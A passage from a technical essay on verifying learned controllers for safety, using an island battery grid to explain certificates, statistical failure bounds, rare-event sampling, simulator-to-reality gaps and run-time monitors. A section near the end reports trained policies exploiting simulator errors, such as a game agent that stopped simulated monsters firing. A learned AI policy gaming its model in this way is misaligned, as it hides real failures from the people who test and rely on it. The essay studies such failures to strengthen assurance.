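The paper also reports a much faster method that checks the conditions only on a random sample of states. It handled ten variables in under ten seconds and showed, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but about 0.1 per cent of the state space. This is weaker than a proof, because the safety guarantee requires the conditions to hold everywhere.

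All these systems have fewer variables than the island, and many of the certificates are tiny neural networks. Clement and colleagues, for instance, use a certificate with two hidden layers of 32 units each. They also replace the equations of motion with a neural network trained to imitate them, so the proof applies to that network rather than to the equations.

Even a valid certificate can leave out most of the safe states. Clement and colleagues found that on one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the certified region contained only 45 per cent of the states from which the controller stayed safe in simulation for 100 steps. Being outside the certified region is therefore weak evidence that a state is dangerous.

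### Counterexamples to a bound on probability

Suppose the specification allows the frequency to leave the band on at most one evening in 10,000. Under the policy that keeps 2.5 MWh in reserve, the frequency leaves the band whenever two generators fail between 18:00 and 22:00. In one such trace, generator 3 might fail at 19:12:05 and generator 7 at 20:40:10. This trace violates the frequency limit, but its probability under the random process assumed earlier is only about 7 in 100 trillion. The engineer would need about 1.3 billion traces like it to show that the policy exceeds the permitted risk.

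The counterexample is therefore a set of traces whose total probability is too high. A single condition can describe them all, so they don't have to be listed one by one. The condition "at least two generators fail before 20:00" has a probability of about 0.00018, which is already above the limit, so the engineer can leave out the rest of the evening. She has to establish how likely the condition is and how often runs that meet it end badly.

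If the model also contains nondeterminism, the counterexample has to fix the nondeterministic choices before the probabilities of violations can be added up. Suppose the model leaves open whether the evening is calm or stormy, and violations have a probability of 0.00006 on a calm evening and 0.00007 on a stormy one. The sum exceeds the limit of 0.0001, but an evening can't be both, so the policy meets the specification either way.

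Certificates can prove bounds on probability too. Kong and colleagues use a function $V$ that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, and decreases on average until the system reaches its goal or an unsafe state. If the system had a greater than $1/\beta$ chance of reaching an unsafe state, the average value of $V$ would rise above 1, which the conditions rule out. The result is

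$$P(\text{the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state}) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A guarantee of 95 per cent requires $\beta = 20$. If the learner reaches only $\beta = 10$, it has proven a probability of at least 90 per cent, but the true probability may still be 95 per cent or higher. When Kong and colleagues trained controllers together with their certificates, they proved a probability of at least 95 per cent for four systems, and every simulated run succeeded.

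A single simulated step can't refute a condition on an average either. The robot on level ground slips backwards a quarter of the time, even though its certificate is valid. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore add up evidence over many steps before they reject a certificate.

### ARIA's plan for storing counterexamples

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funding body behind the Safeguarded AI programme, wants to build this kind of loop into its software. Nora Ammann's May 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme thesis proposes storing certificates beside the world models they certify. When a certificate fails, the software would retrieve the counterexamples, and AI agents would use them and the failed certificate in their next search. The software would also record dead ends and check new facts without rechecking everything already stored.

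An old certificate might be worth keeping because it can be easy to adapt, as in the battery example. If the island upgrades its generators to 11 MW, a complete failure drains the battery faster, and the function $0.18r + 0.1 - c$ no longer decreases. An agent that starts from the stored function only has to change 0.18 to 0.19 to meet all the conditions for the new generators, and checking this takes three short calculations.

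The store would have to separate states that break a certificate from traces that violate the specification. The state with six minutes to go and 1.1 MWh in the battery is useful for training the next candidate certificate, but an agent that mistook it for a policy failure might try to repair a policy that was already safe. Each entry would also need to record which version of the model it came from. For now, the storage design is a list of goals, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

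### What a prover adds to simulation

The main advantage of a prover is that it doesn't miss violations in the region it covers. Work by Clement and colleagues gives some idea of how much a search can miss. Their method first searches for states that break the candidate certificate, and calls the prover only after several rounds in a row have found none. To search more widely, it estimates whole regions where the certificate's conditions fail and samples states from them. On a model racing car, it still needed about six prover calls on average to get a valid certificate. Every call before the last either found a violation that the search had missed or gave no answer.

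The older method in the comparison, which searches only near known states, needed nine calls on average for the robot arm and ran out of time on the racing car without finding a certificate. Plain random sampling did well enough on a pendulum with two variables, but never led to a certificate for the robot arm, which has six. These were searches for flaws in certificates, so the figures don't measure how often a search overlooks a flaw in a policy.

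Full coverage of five variables took Kong and colleagues 32 hours, long enough for the island's simulator to complete about 114 million runs. For a system of that size or larger, a developer would probably do better to prove the easy cases and search the rest.

For example, the engineer could prove that the policy with 4.5 MWh in reserve survives any single loss. If two losses are at least 45 minutes apart, the battery recharges fully in between, so this proof covers both. About two thirds of all pairs of times are that far apart. A random search of the remaining third needs about 126 runs on average to find a violation, compared with 370 before. In a simulator that runs in real time, this saves more than a month.

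## What a search that finds nothing establishes

After repairing the policy, the engineer may search for a week and find no further violation. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) describe what can be concluded from such a result as an important open question, and they say the lack of an answer is why falsification is not used in certification. What the engineer can conclude depends mostly on how she chose her runs. Her conclusion also applies only to the model, since simulated runs cannot show that the model matches the real grid.

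She might report any of four results, which are easy to confuse:

| Result | What she can claim about the model | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| No violation found | These particular runs were safe | Any search |
| Estimated failure probability | The policy fails on roughly one evening in 100,000 | A probability for every disturbance |
| Statistical upper bound | The policy fails on at most 3 evenings in 10,000, according to a method that is wrong at most one time in 20 | Independent random runs with known probabilities |
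| Sound upper bound | The policy fails with probability at most *p*, without exception | An argument that covers every input |

Corso and colleagues likewise treat finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks. They define the failure probability as the expected fraction of runs that fail when the disturbances are drawn from a model of them.

### Independent runs without a violation

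Suppose the policy fails on a fraction $p$ of evenings, and the simulator draws each evening independently from the model's random process. The chance that $N$ evenings all pass is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. It equals 5 per cent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/N$, fewer than one batch of $N$ evenings in 20 would pass without a violation, so the engineer can report $3/N$ as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 safe evenings, the bound is about 0.0003. To claim a rate below one in a million, she needs about three million safe evenings. The island's simulator runs these in 50 minutes, but a simulator that ran in real time would need nearly 1,400 years.

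The same reasoning applies to the million safe miles from which Dalrymple and colleagues infer a car's probable failure rate. If we treat each mile as an independent trial, a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. A million safe miles therefore give only 63 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower than that, and the car would have to cover three million miles without a failure to raise the confidence to 95 per cent.

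A bound can be correct even though the policy has a serious fault. Under the random process assumed earlier, the policy with 4.5 MWh in reserve fails about one evening in 8,500. A batch of 10,000 random evenings has a 31 per cent chance of containing no failure. The engineer would then report a correct bound of 0.0003 but miss a fault that a search over pairs of failures finds in a few hundred runs.

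She can still state a bound if she finds a violation. With one violation in 10,000 evenings, the bound rises to about 0.00047, and with two to about 0.00063. But if she repairs the policy, she has to start counting again. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) builds this rule into a training loop for robots. The loop adds each counterexample to the training scenarios, optimises the policy again and restarts the statistical test, so the guarantee covers only the final policy that passes.

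Repeated attempts also give bad policies more chances to pass. If 20 successive versions all fail slightly more often than the bound allows, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The engineer can correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent error allowance among the attempts she is willing to make. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the bound rises from $3/N$ to $5.3/N$.

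Redundant equipment can reduce the number of runs needed to support a very low bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, a standard engineering method for combining the failure rates of components. When either of two components can do the job alone, the system fails only if both do. If each fails on at most one evening in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on at most one evening in a million. About 3,000 safe runs of each component would support that bound with 90 per cent confidence overall. But two batteries that follow the same policy would probably run empty on the same evening, so the calculation wouldn't apply to them.

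### Why a search program's runs don't count

The derivation assumed that the runs were independent and came from the model's own distribution. An optimiser uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so its runs meet neither condition.

Suppose simulated annealing gets stuck, as in the earlier example, around two complete generator failures three hours apart, and all of its 10,000 runs pass. Putting $N = 10{,}000$ into the formula would give a bound of 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent. Yet about 0.27 per cent of all combinations of failure times and sizes defeat the policy with 4.5 MWh, which is nine times the supposed bound. Pedrielli and colleagues explain that search tools are fast because they sample unevenly, which also makes their safe runs hard to interpret.

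A search that finds nothing is some evidence that no violation exists. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the tool finds violations that do exist, which nobody knows for a new system. On known systems, the rate varies widely. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lists results for a difficult requirement from the competition's model of five cars. One tool found a violation in all ten attempts, while four others succeeded in seven, four, two and one. If a tool finds an existing violation one time in ten, an unsuccessful attempt lowers the odds that there is one by only a tenth.

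Once the search is over and the policy is final, the engineer can get a proper bound by drawing a fresh batch of random evenings and applying the formula to that batch alone. On the island, 10,000 extra evenings take ten seconds.

### An opponent's choices have no distribution

This remedy is unavailable if the model leaves the failure times open without giving them probabilities, because there is then no distribution to sample an evening from.

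The engineer could invent a distribution, for instance by letting a generator fail at a random second of the day. For the earlier policy that leaves the battery empty for one second each day, ten thousand random choices would miss that second 89 per cent of the time, and the formula would then give a bound of 0.0003. The bound would be valid for the invented distribution, but against an opponent who picks that second, the failure probability is 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a real attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

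Sampling can still handle an opponent with few options. The engineer fixes each option in turn, samples the remaining random events, such as swings in demand, and takes the worst of the resulting bounds. But an opponent who can switch off any one generator at any whole second between 18:00 and 22:00 has 144,000 options. Getting every bound down to 0.0003, with 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, takes about 50,000 safe runs per option. That is about seven billion runs, or 83 days on the island's simulator. If the opponent can switch off two generators, there are more than nine billion options, and an opponent who can watch the battery before choosing has far more.

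### Estimating rare failures

When probabilities are available but failures are rare, plain random sampling is inefficient because most runs contain no failure. If a policy fails with a small probability $p$, the typical relative error of an estimate of $p$ from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 observed failures, or 100 million runs if $p$ is one in a million.

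*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. It weights each run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

For example, take the policy that keeps 5 MWh in reserve and doesn't recharge until 22:30, so that any three generator failures defeat it. Each generator fails during the evening with probability $q \approx 0.004$. The engineer raises this to $q' = 0.3$ and draws the times of the failures as before. A run with $k$ failures then has the weight

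$$w_k = \left(\frac{q}{q'}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}\right)^{10-k}.$$

In 10,000 runs, she can expect the following:

| Generator failures | Number of runs | Weight of each run | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,668 | 0.0000278 | 0.0742 |
| 4 | 2,001 | 0.00000026 | 0.0005 |
| 5 or more | 1,503 | Below 0.000000003 | Below 0.00001 |

The weights add up to about 0.0747. Dividing by 10,000 gives a failure probability of 7.5 in a million, or one evening in 134,000, which agrees with the exact calculation. The typical error is about 1.6 per cent. Plain sampling would need roughly 500 million runs to be as precise.

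That small error can be misleading. Suppose the policy also fails on one in 10,000 of the evenings without a generator failure, when an unusual pattern of demand makes the battery discharge at full power and push the frequency above 50.5 Hz. In the original model, 96 per cent of evenings have no generator failure, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in the altered simulation, so 10,000 altered runs have a 97 per cent chance of missing this second fault. If they missed it, the engineer would still report 7.5 in a million, with an apparent error of 1.6 per cent, although the true figure is nearly 14 times higher. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would have had a 62 per cent chance of finding the fault.

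A *defensive mixture* reduces this risk by drawing some of the runs from the original model. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first learn where failures are likely, then draw a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs from that region and the rest as usual. No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which allows them to prove an upper bound. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

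$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. (The theorem as printed extends the root over the last term, but the proof has the form given here.)

The last term allows for failures that no run has encountered, and it makes the method a poor choice for a policy that never fails in testing. With 95 per cent confidence and half the runs drawn as usual, a batch with no violations gives a bound of about $17/N$, compared with $3/N$ for plain sampling. Importance sampling is useful when failures occur and the engineer wants to know how often.

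Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a drone with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with a permitted error probability of one in a million, the bound on the failure probability was 0.0138. Plain sampling gave a bound of 0.0143, and a separate estimate from 100 million runs put the true value near 0.0137. The learned region left out some of the failures, but the bound held because 85 per cent of the runs came from the ordinary distribution. In their other test, a car braking behind another, the failure probability was about 0.008. Neither failure is very rare, so the experiments give little evidence of how the bound performs when the failure probability is one in a million.

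*Multilevel splitting* leaves the model's probabilities alone and instead breaks a rare failure into less rare steps. For the policy with 5 MWh, the engineer simulates 10,000 evenings and saves the state of the simulator whenever a first generator fails, which happens in about 392 of them. She then starts 10,000 new runs from copies of those saved states, with fresh random numbers. About 179 of these have a second failure. Another 10,000 runs from there produce about 106 third failures. The estimate is the product of the three fractions:

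$$0.0392 \times 0.0179 \times 0.0106 \approx 0.0000074$$

The splitting estimate has a typical error of about 13 per cent, or somewhat more because many runs share the same beginning. Plain sampling would need more than seven million runs to match that. Splitting is convenient for large simulators because the engineer only needs to be able to save a state and restart from it. But she also has to choose the steps, and each stage continues only the runs that reached the previous step. After the first stage, every run contains a generator failure, so none of them can reveal the fault that occurs on evenings without a generator failure.

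### Covering the gaps between runs

A sound bound has to account for the inputs that nobody simulated. It can do this if the score cannot change too quickly. A score $\rho$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if

$$|\rho(x) - \rho(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $y$. If every input lies within a distance $r$ of some simulated one, the score can never be more than $Lr$ below the lowest score observed.

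Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, $L$ is 1, and the lowest robustness in the sample is 0.04. The gaps are then harmless if $r$ is at most 0.04. If the engineer divides the cube into small cubes of width $h$ and simulates the centre of each, the points farthest from a simulated input are the small cubes' corners, at a distance of $h\sqrt d/2$. She therefore needs $12.5\sqrt d$ points along each side, rounded up. In four dimensions she needs 25 points per side, or $25^4 = 390{,}625$ runs, which take the island's simulator six and a half minutes. In twenty dimensions she needs 56 points per side, or about $10^{35}$ runs.

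The constant is often larger than 1. With the policy that recharges between failures, moving two losses one minute closer together can lower the minimum charge by 1/12 MWh. If each parameter's range is scaled to one unit, the constant for the charge is about 28.5 MWh. With 6 MWh in reserve, the charge never falls below 1 MWh, and about 700,000 runs would be enough to prove that no pair of losses empties the battery. The refinement loop described earlier proved this with five bands of charge.

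Not every score has such a constant. The frequency score jumps when the battery runs out, so no finite $L$ works. The engineer also has to derive the constant from the model's equations, because an estimate based on the steepest change among her runs may be too low: an unexplored region could be steeper. Without a valid constant, the coverage figures at level 8 of the verifier scale don't bound the risk either.

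Part-X, the variant of Bayesian optimisation mentioned earlier, relies on statistical models of the score instead of a strict limit. If the predicted minimum in a region stays above zero after allowing for uncertainty, Part-X provisionally classifies the region as safe. It also estimates what share of the space leads to violations. Engineers can apply it to runs chosen by another search tool, and it is one of the few ways to get such an estimate from those runs. But the fitted model may miss a sharp drop in the score between runs.

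### Conformal prediction and other recent guarantees

Many recent guarantees for systems with learned components rely on *conformal prediction*. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys how it is used to check such systems before deployment and monitor them in operation. The method makes no assumptions about the smoothness of the score or the shape of its distribution.

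A counting argument limits the chance that a new evening will score lower than every evening already scored. Suppose the engineer has scored $N$ evenings and draws one more. If all $N+1$ evenings are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it scores lower than all the others is therefore at most $1/(N+1)$. For example, if the lowest of 10,000 scores was 0.04, the chance that the next evening scores below 0.04 is at most 1 in 10,001.

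This is about a third of $3/N$ because it is an average over all the batches the engineer might have drawn, including unlucky ones with too few bad evenings. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) relates the two figures. It considers $N$ independent starting states from the distribution in which the system will operate, $k$ of which lead to failure, and gives the probability of safe operation a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. With no failures, the mean of this distribution corresponds to a failure probability of $1/(N+1)$, and its fifth percentile is $0.05^{1/N}$, the bound derived above. So for a plain verdict of safe or unsafe, conformal prediction gives the same answer as counting.

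*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares conformal prediction with two other methods for bounding the states a system can reach. The holdout method reserves some runs and counts how many leave the predicted set. Scenario optimisation fits the set to sampled runs and derives a guarantee from the same runs, so it needs no separate test data. In this comparison, however, it requires the fitting problem to be convex, which rules out most neural networks. All three methods give guarantees that hold with a stated confidence, assuming the runs are independent and come from a single distribution.

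This assumption is easier to meet with a simulator than with field data, because the engineer controls how the evenings are sampled. But she can't count each second of an evening as a separate run, since the charge at one second largely determines the charge at the next. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that a changing distribution also invalidates the standard method, and points to newer variants that handle time series and other data that are not exchangeable.

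These guarantees also don't limit what happens in the remaining cases. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set that contains the next run with a chosen probability need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach. The battery may keep at least 2 MWh on 9,999 evenings out of 10,000 and run empty on the other.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

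Given unlimited time, random sampling will hit any failure region that has a positive probability. Pedrielli and colleagues note that global search algorithms have a similar guarantee of eventually finding the lowest score. The engineer cannot use either guarantee to decide when to stop. However large $N$ is, $N$ random runs will miss a region with a probability below about $0.05/N$ at least 95 per cent of the time.

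The importance-sampling example shows that an estimate can seem to have converged long before it is correct. Without the defensive mixture, the fault on evenings without a generator failure first appears after about 354,000 runs on average. Until then, the estimate stays close to 7.5 in a million and its apparent error keeps shrinking, so an engineer who stopped at 300,000 runs without seeing the fault would have good reason to think the estimate had settled. The run that reveals the fault has a weight of 34. If it occurs near run 354,000, it raises the estimate about fourteenfold, to roughly the correct value.

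### Dickson and Ammann on estimates and proofs

Advocates and critics of GS AI disagree about how much such results are worth. Andrew Dickson, a critic, writes that the advocates' claims would be much more reasonable if they wanted formal models only for "very rough estimates of tolerances or failure rates". He objects that they instead expect proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. But he finds an estimate that a DNA synthesiser will produce a dangerous pathogen one per cent of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

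Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this is a "false dichotomy". She distinguishes three kinds of proof. One shows that a statement is true, for instance that two subsystems never operate at the same time. Another establishes a sound bound, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a subsystem gets hotter than 15°C. The weakest shows that an estimate will converge to the right value with enough computation. She also denies that GS AI promises "100% safety".

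Ammann is right that a guarantee doesn't have to put the risk at zero. A proven limit of 1 per cent is also a guarantee, which Dickson leaves out when contrasting rough estimates with proofs of perfection. But Ammann's list omits the statistical upper bound, the most useful result a developer is likely to get without a proof. It is weaker than a sound bound, because it may be wrong for one batch of runs in 20, but more useful than convergence in the limit, because it gives a number after a known number of runs. It also answers part of Dickson's complaint, since an engineer can do considerably better than a very rough estimate within a model that assigns probabilities to every disturbance.

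Dickson's doubts have more force where sampling gives no bound, as with an opponent's choices, because the advocates need a proof there. One sceptic, who attended the workshop where the GS AI paper was drafted, commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and tight enough to be informative. His claim is empirical, and the certificates described in the previous section support it only in part, because they are sound and informative relative to their models, though those models have no more than nine variables. He adds that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee, but he overlooks that Ammann's guarantees are relative to a model, which a monitor can check against incoming data.

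The practical difference between a statistical bound and a proof depends on how much risk people will tolerate. If failures are random and one in 10,000 evenings is acceptable, 30 seconds of runs on the island's simulator without a violation can support the claim that failures are no more frequent than that. For one in a billion, it takes 35 days of such runs. If the specification has to hold against an opponent with billions of options, the engineer needs a proof or a limit on how quickly the score can change.

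## Whether results in the model hold in the world

Suppose the island's engineer has two results from her simulator: one run in which two generator failures empty the battery, and 10,000 random evenings without a violation. If the first result is wrong about the real grid, she loses a few days to an investigation. If the second is wrong, the islanders may lose their power. A simulator can be reliable in one direction and poor in the other, so each direction needs its own measurement:

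$$P(\text{real run fails} \mid \text{simulated run fails}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{real run fails} \mid \text{simulated run passes})$$

The first should be high and the second low. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the second the false clearance risk. Researchers estimate both by running the same cases in the simulator and on a physical system.

### Simulated cases on physical systems

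In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Seshia and colleagues did this with a self-driving car. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. The cases differed only in when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before stopping and how long he stood still. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

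About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe cases, and two safe by a wide margin. They made 23 runs with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight runs of unsafe cases were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of safe cases, 14 were safe. The other was a run of a case close to the unsafe ones, and the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

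One failure in 15 is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because the sample is small. Even if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 28 per cent would produce a result this good one time in 20. A simulator also passes far more cases than it fails, so most real failures could be among the cases it passed. For example, if the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 that the simulator classed as unsafe would be unsafe in reality, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 it classed as safe. The figure of 85 is probably much too high, because the researchers chose safe cases near the failures for the track tests.

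*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) found a much larger gap between the two directions. It tested a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot round a taped track using its camera. A search program looked for patches of image noise that would make the robot leave the track. The researchers took 60 of these patches, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and tried each one once on the real robot. They compared each result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

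The robot failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulator predicted a failure, but also in 28 of the 59 where it predicted a safe lap. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because 43 of the 60 patterns made the real robot fail, so always predicting failure would have been right 72 per cent of the time. The second figure may have been lower if the tracks had matched better. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which leave less room to recover.

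Zhan and colleagues studied a home where an AI agent controls the lights, and checked only cases that had passed in simulation. In their main calibration test for a single light, all 240 trials had passed in simulation. The specification called for a check a fraction of a second after the command, and in 42 trials a camera showed that the light had not yet done what the agent had asked. All 240 trials passed once the lights had settled, so the simulator had predicted the final state correctly but not how quickly the light would reach it. A brief delay hardly matters for a lamp, but in an earlier example a battery that took 0.85 seconds to react was too late to keep the frequency within the band.

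| Source | Simulated failures that also failed in reality | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Sohail and colleagues | 58 of 61 | 28 of 59 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Not tested | 42 of 240 at the early check, 0 of 240 after settling |

The rates differ too much for an engineer to apply one to her own system. They depend on the simulator, the specification and how the researchers chose their cases. But in all three experiments, real failures occurred that the simulator had not predicted.

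### Whether a second simulator helps

Physical tests take a lot of time and labour. On the Californian track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. Repeating the case in another simulator takes less work. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs driving tests in three simulators. It treats a failure as a true defect of the driving system if it occurs in all three, and as invalid if it occurs in only some.

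Checking whether a failure recurs in other simulators is a reasonable way to discard failures caused by a bug in one. Treating every failure that doesn't recur as invalid is riskier, because the one simulator that shows it may be the only one that models its cause. Agreement on a pass is even weaker evidence, because the simulators may all leave out the same thing. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of their trials in a second smart-home simulator, and its results matched the first's in every case that both could evaluate, but neither simulator modelled the delay before a real lamp goes dark.

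Measurements of the real devices were more useful. Zhan and colleagues used them to predict which simulated passes would fail on a new task, in which opening a door switches a lamp. In all eleven test sessions, their predictions beat a baseline that ignored which property was being checked. But a simple table of each device's past delays beat them in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

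### Learned simulators and paired trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses Google's video model Veo instead of a hand-built simulator. The researchers searched it for unsafe behaviour in policies that control robots, then reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. These examples show that a learned simulator can reveal real dangers, but not how many it misses.

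The researchers also compared success rates in unfamiliar conditions, such as a new background or distracting objects. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest policy, but also reports that the simulator underestimates absolute success. A high correlation can show an engineer that one kind of condition is harder than another, but not how often the policy will fail, because a simulator that doubled every failure rate would still correlate perfectly with reality.

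A few real trials can correct such a bias. Suppose a developer has $N$ simulated runs and also $n$ pairs, each with a real run and a simulated run of the same case. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, with $s$ for simulated results and $r$ for real ones. A simple corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - s_j).$$

If a robot fails in 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs, and in 100 paired runs the real robot fails 14 times and the simulated one 9 times, the estimated real failure rate is 15 per cent. This is the simulated rate plus the 5-point difference found in the paired runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a method of this kind gives valid confidence intervals for real performance and needs 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials. The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. *When the World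 Is the Test Suite* reports one test in which simulated and real results had a low correlation and the simulated runs did not improve precision at all.

When failures are rare, the number of real trials limits how tightly we can bound their rate. Suppose 10,000 simulated evenings all pass, and another 100 evenings, each run both in the simulator and on the real grid, pass in both. By the rule of three from the previous section, the simulated failure rate is at most 0.03 per cent. But with only 100 paired evenings, up to 3 per cent of evenings could still pass in the simulator and fail on the real grid. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 3 per cent, and a million more simulated evenings would hardly change it.

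### A bound on model error

If the engineer already knows how often the model is wrong, she can transfer a proof with a simple formula, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and someone has proved that the policy is safe in the model for $n$ steps. Then

$$P(\text{the policy is safe in reality for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

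The real system agrees with the model on the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and on each later step with at least the same probability if it has agreed so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. The proof covers any real run that agrees with the model throughout.

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 0.905. If the island's model moves in steps of one second, 1,000 steps cover less than 17 minutes. The bound is 0.942 for ten minutes and 0.24 for the four hours from 18:00 to 22:00. This is a good reason to approve a policy for short periods, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For the bound to reach 0.9999 over the whole evening, the model could be wrong in at most about one second in 144 million. Even if every second counted as an independent check, the engineer would need almost 14 years of data without a single model error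 to support that error rate with 95 per cent confidence.

The bound is often pessimistic because many model errors are harmless. An over-approximation also has fewer chances to be wrong, since it errs only when the real grid does something the model doesn't allow.

The same reasoning extends to results from tests. If the policy fails in the model with probability at most $\delta$, and the model's probabilities for each step are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the real failure probability is at most

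$$\delta + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\delta = 0.0003$ and the values above, this is about 0.095. Almost all of it comes from the model, so more simulated runs would help little until the engineer has a better model.

Counterexamples carry over in a similar way if the simulator predicts a single next state. In the earlier search, the frequency left the band about 1,450 seconds after the first loss of generation. If the same losses occurred on the real grid, its behaviour would match the simulation all the way to the violation with probability at least 0.865. Shorter counterexamples are more likely to carry over, which is another reason to shrink them.

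### Policies that exploit the model's errors

The bound needs an $\varepsilon$ that holds for the states and actions of the policy under test. If $\varepsilon$ holds for every state and action, it doesn't matter how the policy was produced. But an engineer usually measures the model's error rate on existing records, which come from an older policy. A new policy may act differently, and training it in the model makes this more likely.

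Suppose the battery's power converter overheats and shuts down after ten minutes at full power, and the model leaves this out. The old policy never ran at full power for that long, so the model's measured error rate against years of records is zero. A new policy, trained in the model to earn money, sells at the full 20 MW throughout a 15-minute price peak every evening. On the real grid, the converter shuts down ten minutes into each peak, the grid loses 20 MW at once, and the frequency leaves the band 0.4 seconds later.

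Training rewards any behaviour that scores well in the model, whether the score reflects the real world or a mistake in the model. A policy can therefore learn to exploit the model's errors. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy to dodge fireballs inside a neural network that imitated a video game. The policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all, but these didn't work in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the learned simulator more random so that its errors were harder to exploit.

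A search for violations in the same model won't catch this. The search looks for inputs that make the policy fail, so it exploits errors that make the world look more dangerous than it is. Training exploits errors that make the world look safer, and those errors also hide the resulting failures from the search. Finding no violations is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a policy trained in the model than for one engineers developed without it. Testing a trained policy in a separately built simulator makes sense, although that simulator may also leave out the converter's temperature.

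Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that powerful AI systems are likely to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume conditions will change. An $\varepsilon$ measured before deployment may therefore be out of date soon afterwards, even if the policy never exploited anything.

### Monitoring and backup controllers

A run-time monitor checks the model while the policy is in use. On the island, it would take the latest readings and the policy's action, compute which readings the model allows for the next second, and compare them with the actual sensor readings. For example, if an ageing battery now wastes a fifth of its energy, supplying 10 MW for a minute uses 0.21 MWh instead of the expected 0.17. The monitor could detect this difference long before the battery is empty.

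The engineer has to choose how large a deviation triggers an alarm. If ordinary sensor noise triggers one in one second out of 10,000, there will be about three false alarms every two evenings. Raising the threshold or averaging over a longer period reduces false alarms, but real problems then take longer to detect.

After an alarm, something else has to take control. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching a system off can be dangerous, for example if it is driving a car, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For self-driving cars, they suggest a backup that meets a smaller set of core safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. On the island, the fixed discharge rule described earlier could serve as the backup.

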